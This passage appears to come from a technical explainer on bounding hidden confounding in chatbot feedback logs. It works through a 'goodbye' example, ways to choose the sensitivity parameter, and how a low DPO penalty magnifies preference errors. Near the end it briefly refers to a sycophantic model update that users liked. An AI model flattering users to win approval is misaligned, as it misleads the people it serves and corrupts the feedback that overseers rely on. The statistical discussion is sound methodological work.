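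Lin and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as the standard. They removed categories such as exercise and healing from their summary of the posts, and separately masked drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". Losing this much information did not make the estimated effect negative. But the ordinary confidence interval already included zero, so the main source of doubt was the estimate's imprecision rather than its sensitivity to omitted variables.

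Lin and colleagues assume that all the confounding is in the text, as it is when a platform assigns texts to readers at random. Their application therefore suits bundled features, such as headings that accompany thorough answers, but not a user's unrecorded plans. The formula can also cover hidden variables outside the text. In the goodbye example, the robustness value is 0.16. Knowing who was leaving would explain only about 3.5% of the remaining variation in hearts, but it would change the weights so much that the product C_Y · C_D is 0.26. A variable that barely predicts approval can therefore overturn a conclusion if it strongly influences the responses.

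For a real model, sensitivity bounds on whole responses would be useless because small influences on individual words multiply. If a hidden variable made each of 300 words 1% more likely, it would make the whole response about 20 times as likely. An analyst therefore has to reduce responses to a few features, and the bounds cover only the features someone thought to test.

Features also change together. Suppose a user's plan to leave makes a farewell, an exclamation mark and the absence of a follow-up question each 1.5 times as likely, independently of one another. A reply with all three then becomes 3.4 times as likely. A limit of 1.5 might be reasonable for each feature separately but much too low for the cheerful closing style the model learns. It would be safer to calculate bounds for the whole style as one feature.

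The nominal propensity is another source of error, because with text the analyst needs a classifier to estimate how likely a goodbye was in each context. If the classifier predicts 10% where the correct figure is 20%, the odds are wrong by a factor of 2.25, which equals the tipping point in the goodbye example. Better classifiers and more data can reduce this error, but not the error from hidden confounding.

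Sensitivity bounds are unnecessary for pairs that one model sampled from the same fully recorded input, where Λ is 1. They are most useful when people wrote the answers, when users chose their own model, or when the logs omit part of the model's input.

### How to choose Λ

The log can't reveal Λ, so any choice needs information from elsewhere.

Analysts often use recorded variables as benchmarks. They leave out each one in turn, measure how much the estimated odds of the response change, and assume that the hidden variable has no larger effect. Jin and colleagues did this for their social programmes. The result can depend heavily on the benchmark. In the intensive-care data, Pace and colleagues measured the largest ratio between the probabilities of a treatment for patients who differed only in the hidden variable. The ratio was 1.2 when they hid intoxication, 48 when they hid age and about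 200 when they hid all 14 variables. Since the odds for two groups can differ by at most a factor of Λ², a ratio of 48 requires a Λ of at least 6.9.

For a chatbot, natural benchmarks would be conversation length, time of day and the user's previous ratings. They would help only if the unrecorded variables resemble the recorded ones. But a user's unrecorded decision to leave probably affects a goodbye much more than the time of day does.

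A small randomized sample gives firmer information. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses randomized trials to test whether hidden confounding exceeds a given strength and to estimate a lower bound on that strength. In the goodbye example, suppose the developer sends a goodbye at random in 1,000 turns and gets 76 hearts. The 95% confidence interval for the heart rate has an upper limit of about 9.2%, and the log is consistent with a rate that low only if Λ is at least 4.5, twice the tipping point. Even a huge randomized sample would raise this lower bound only to 7.2, because the outcome doesn't reveal everything about how the assistant chose its replies.

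Jin and colleagues used randomly assigned eligibility for job training in a similar way. They raised Λ until the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than the lower bound from the randomized eligibility.

A good experiment makes the sensitivity bounds unnecessary for the feature it tests. It can also suggest a plausible Λ for other features in the same log, but choosing that Λ is still a judgment, since the assistant may use hidden information more for goodbyes than for headings. If the experiment's sample is too small to rely on alone, researchers can combine it with the log. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of doing this and found that none was best in every setting.

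A developer can also check Λ by running the old model again, which is rarely possible in medicine because a doctor's past decisions can't be repeated. Suppose the developer still has the assistant from the goodbye example and can collect the full text of a few hundred conversations, perhaps from users who agree to share them. Sampling many replies to each conversation would show that the assistant says goodbye 80% of the time in some and 5% in others. Comparing these rates with the nominal 20% gives Λ = 16, without showing users anything new. This works because the model could only have responded to what was in its full input. The check doesn't capture confounding from users choosing which model to use, and it doesn't work for answers that people wrote.

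### How a low β magnifies the remaining error

The tipping point concerns only which response is better. DPO and RLHF also depend on how much better it is, and the penalty strength β determines how much an error in that margin changes the model. The following calculation is not from published work.

Suppose that hidden variables can multiply or divide the odds of preferring one response to another by a factor of Γ. The reward gap, which is the logarithm of those odds, can then be wrong by ln Γ. Since the optimal policy divides that gap by β, its odds of giving one response instead of the other can be wrong by a factor of

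Γ^(1/β)

| Γ | Error in the model's odds, β = 0.5 | Error in the model's odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.1 | 1.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.3-fold | 58-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 1,024-fold |

A Γ of 1.5 is the difference between winning 50% of comparisons and winning 60%. With β = 0.1 and only two possible responses, it could raise the probability of a response from the correct 1% to 37%. Keeping the error in the odds below a factor of 2 would require a Γ of at most 1.07, so the developer would need to rule out a true win rate above 51.7% when the observed rate is 50%.

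These figures describe the optimum, and training may stop short of it. In Loghmani's forum experiment, DPO moved the log-odds about 70% as far as the formula predicts. The same shortfall would reduce the 58-fold error to about 17-fold. Raising β reduces the error further, but it also reduces what the model learns from genuine preferences.

Γ limits the error in the preferences and Λ limits the hidden influence on the responses, but the two are related. In the goodbye example, the odds that a goodbye wins are 2.6 to 1 in the log. With confounding of Λ = 1.5, the true odds could be anywhere between 1.6 and 4.5, so Γ is about 1.7. This is why the table of bounds shows a wide range of optimal goodbye rates at Λ = 1.5, even though goodbyes are certain to be better at that level.

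### What the bounds can certify

If a developer can defend a limit on Λ, the bounds give a guarantee about approval. An analyst with good reason to believe that Λ was at most 1.5 in the goodbye log could be sure that goodbyes earned more hearts, apart from sampling error. If the tipping point is lower than any plausible Λ, the developer knows that the question can't be settled from the log and that an experiment is worth running. Even a high tipping point doesn't help if Λ might exceed it.

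The guarantee holds only with overlap. If the assistant never said goodbye in a certain kind of conversation, the log contains no reactions to goodbyes there to reweight, whatever the value of Λ.

Selective feedback needs a separate limit, because the bounds for the goodbye example count every turn without a heart as a zero and so don't show how many users were satisfied. The same inequality can be applied to the chance of leaving a rating, and Dorn and Guo note that survey researchers have used it this way. In the earlier example, where finishing users rated 10% of replies and mid-task users 2%, Λ for leaving a rating is about 3.1. Although 73% of the ratings were positive, the bounds put true approval between 26% and 90%, a range that includes the correct 60%.

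No value of Λ accounts for measurement bias. For example, if OpenAI assigned users at random in its test of the April 2025 update, Λ was 1 and the bounds would have shrunk to a single, accurate estimate of how much users liked a sycophantic model.

An analyst can explicitly allow for this gap. At Λ = 1.5, the rate of hearts is at least 5.8 percentage points higher for goodbyes than for other replies. The conclusion that goodbyes are better for users then holds only if hearts overstate the benefit of goodbyes, relative to other replies, by less than 5.8 points. The analyst can't check this from the log, but experts could estimate the overstatement by judging a random sample of both kinds of reply.
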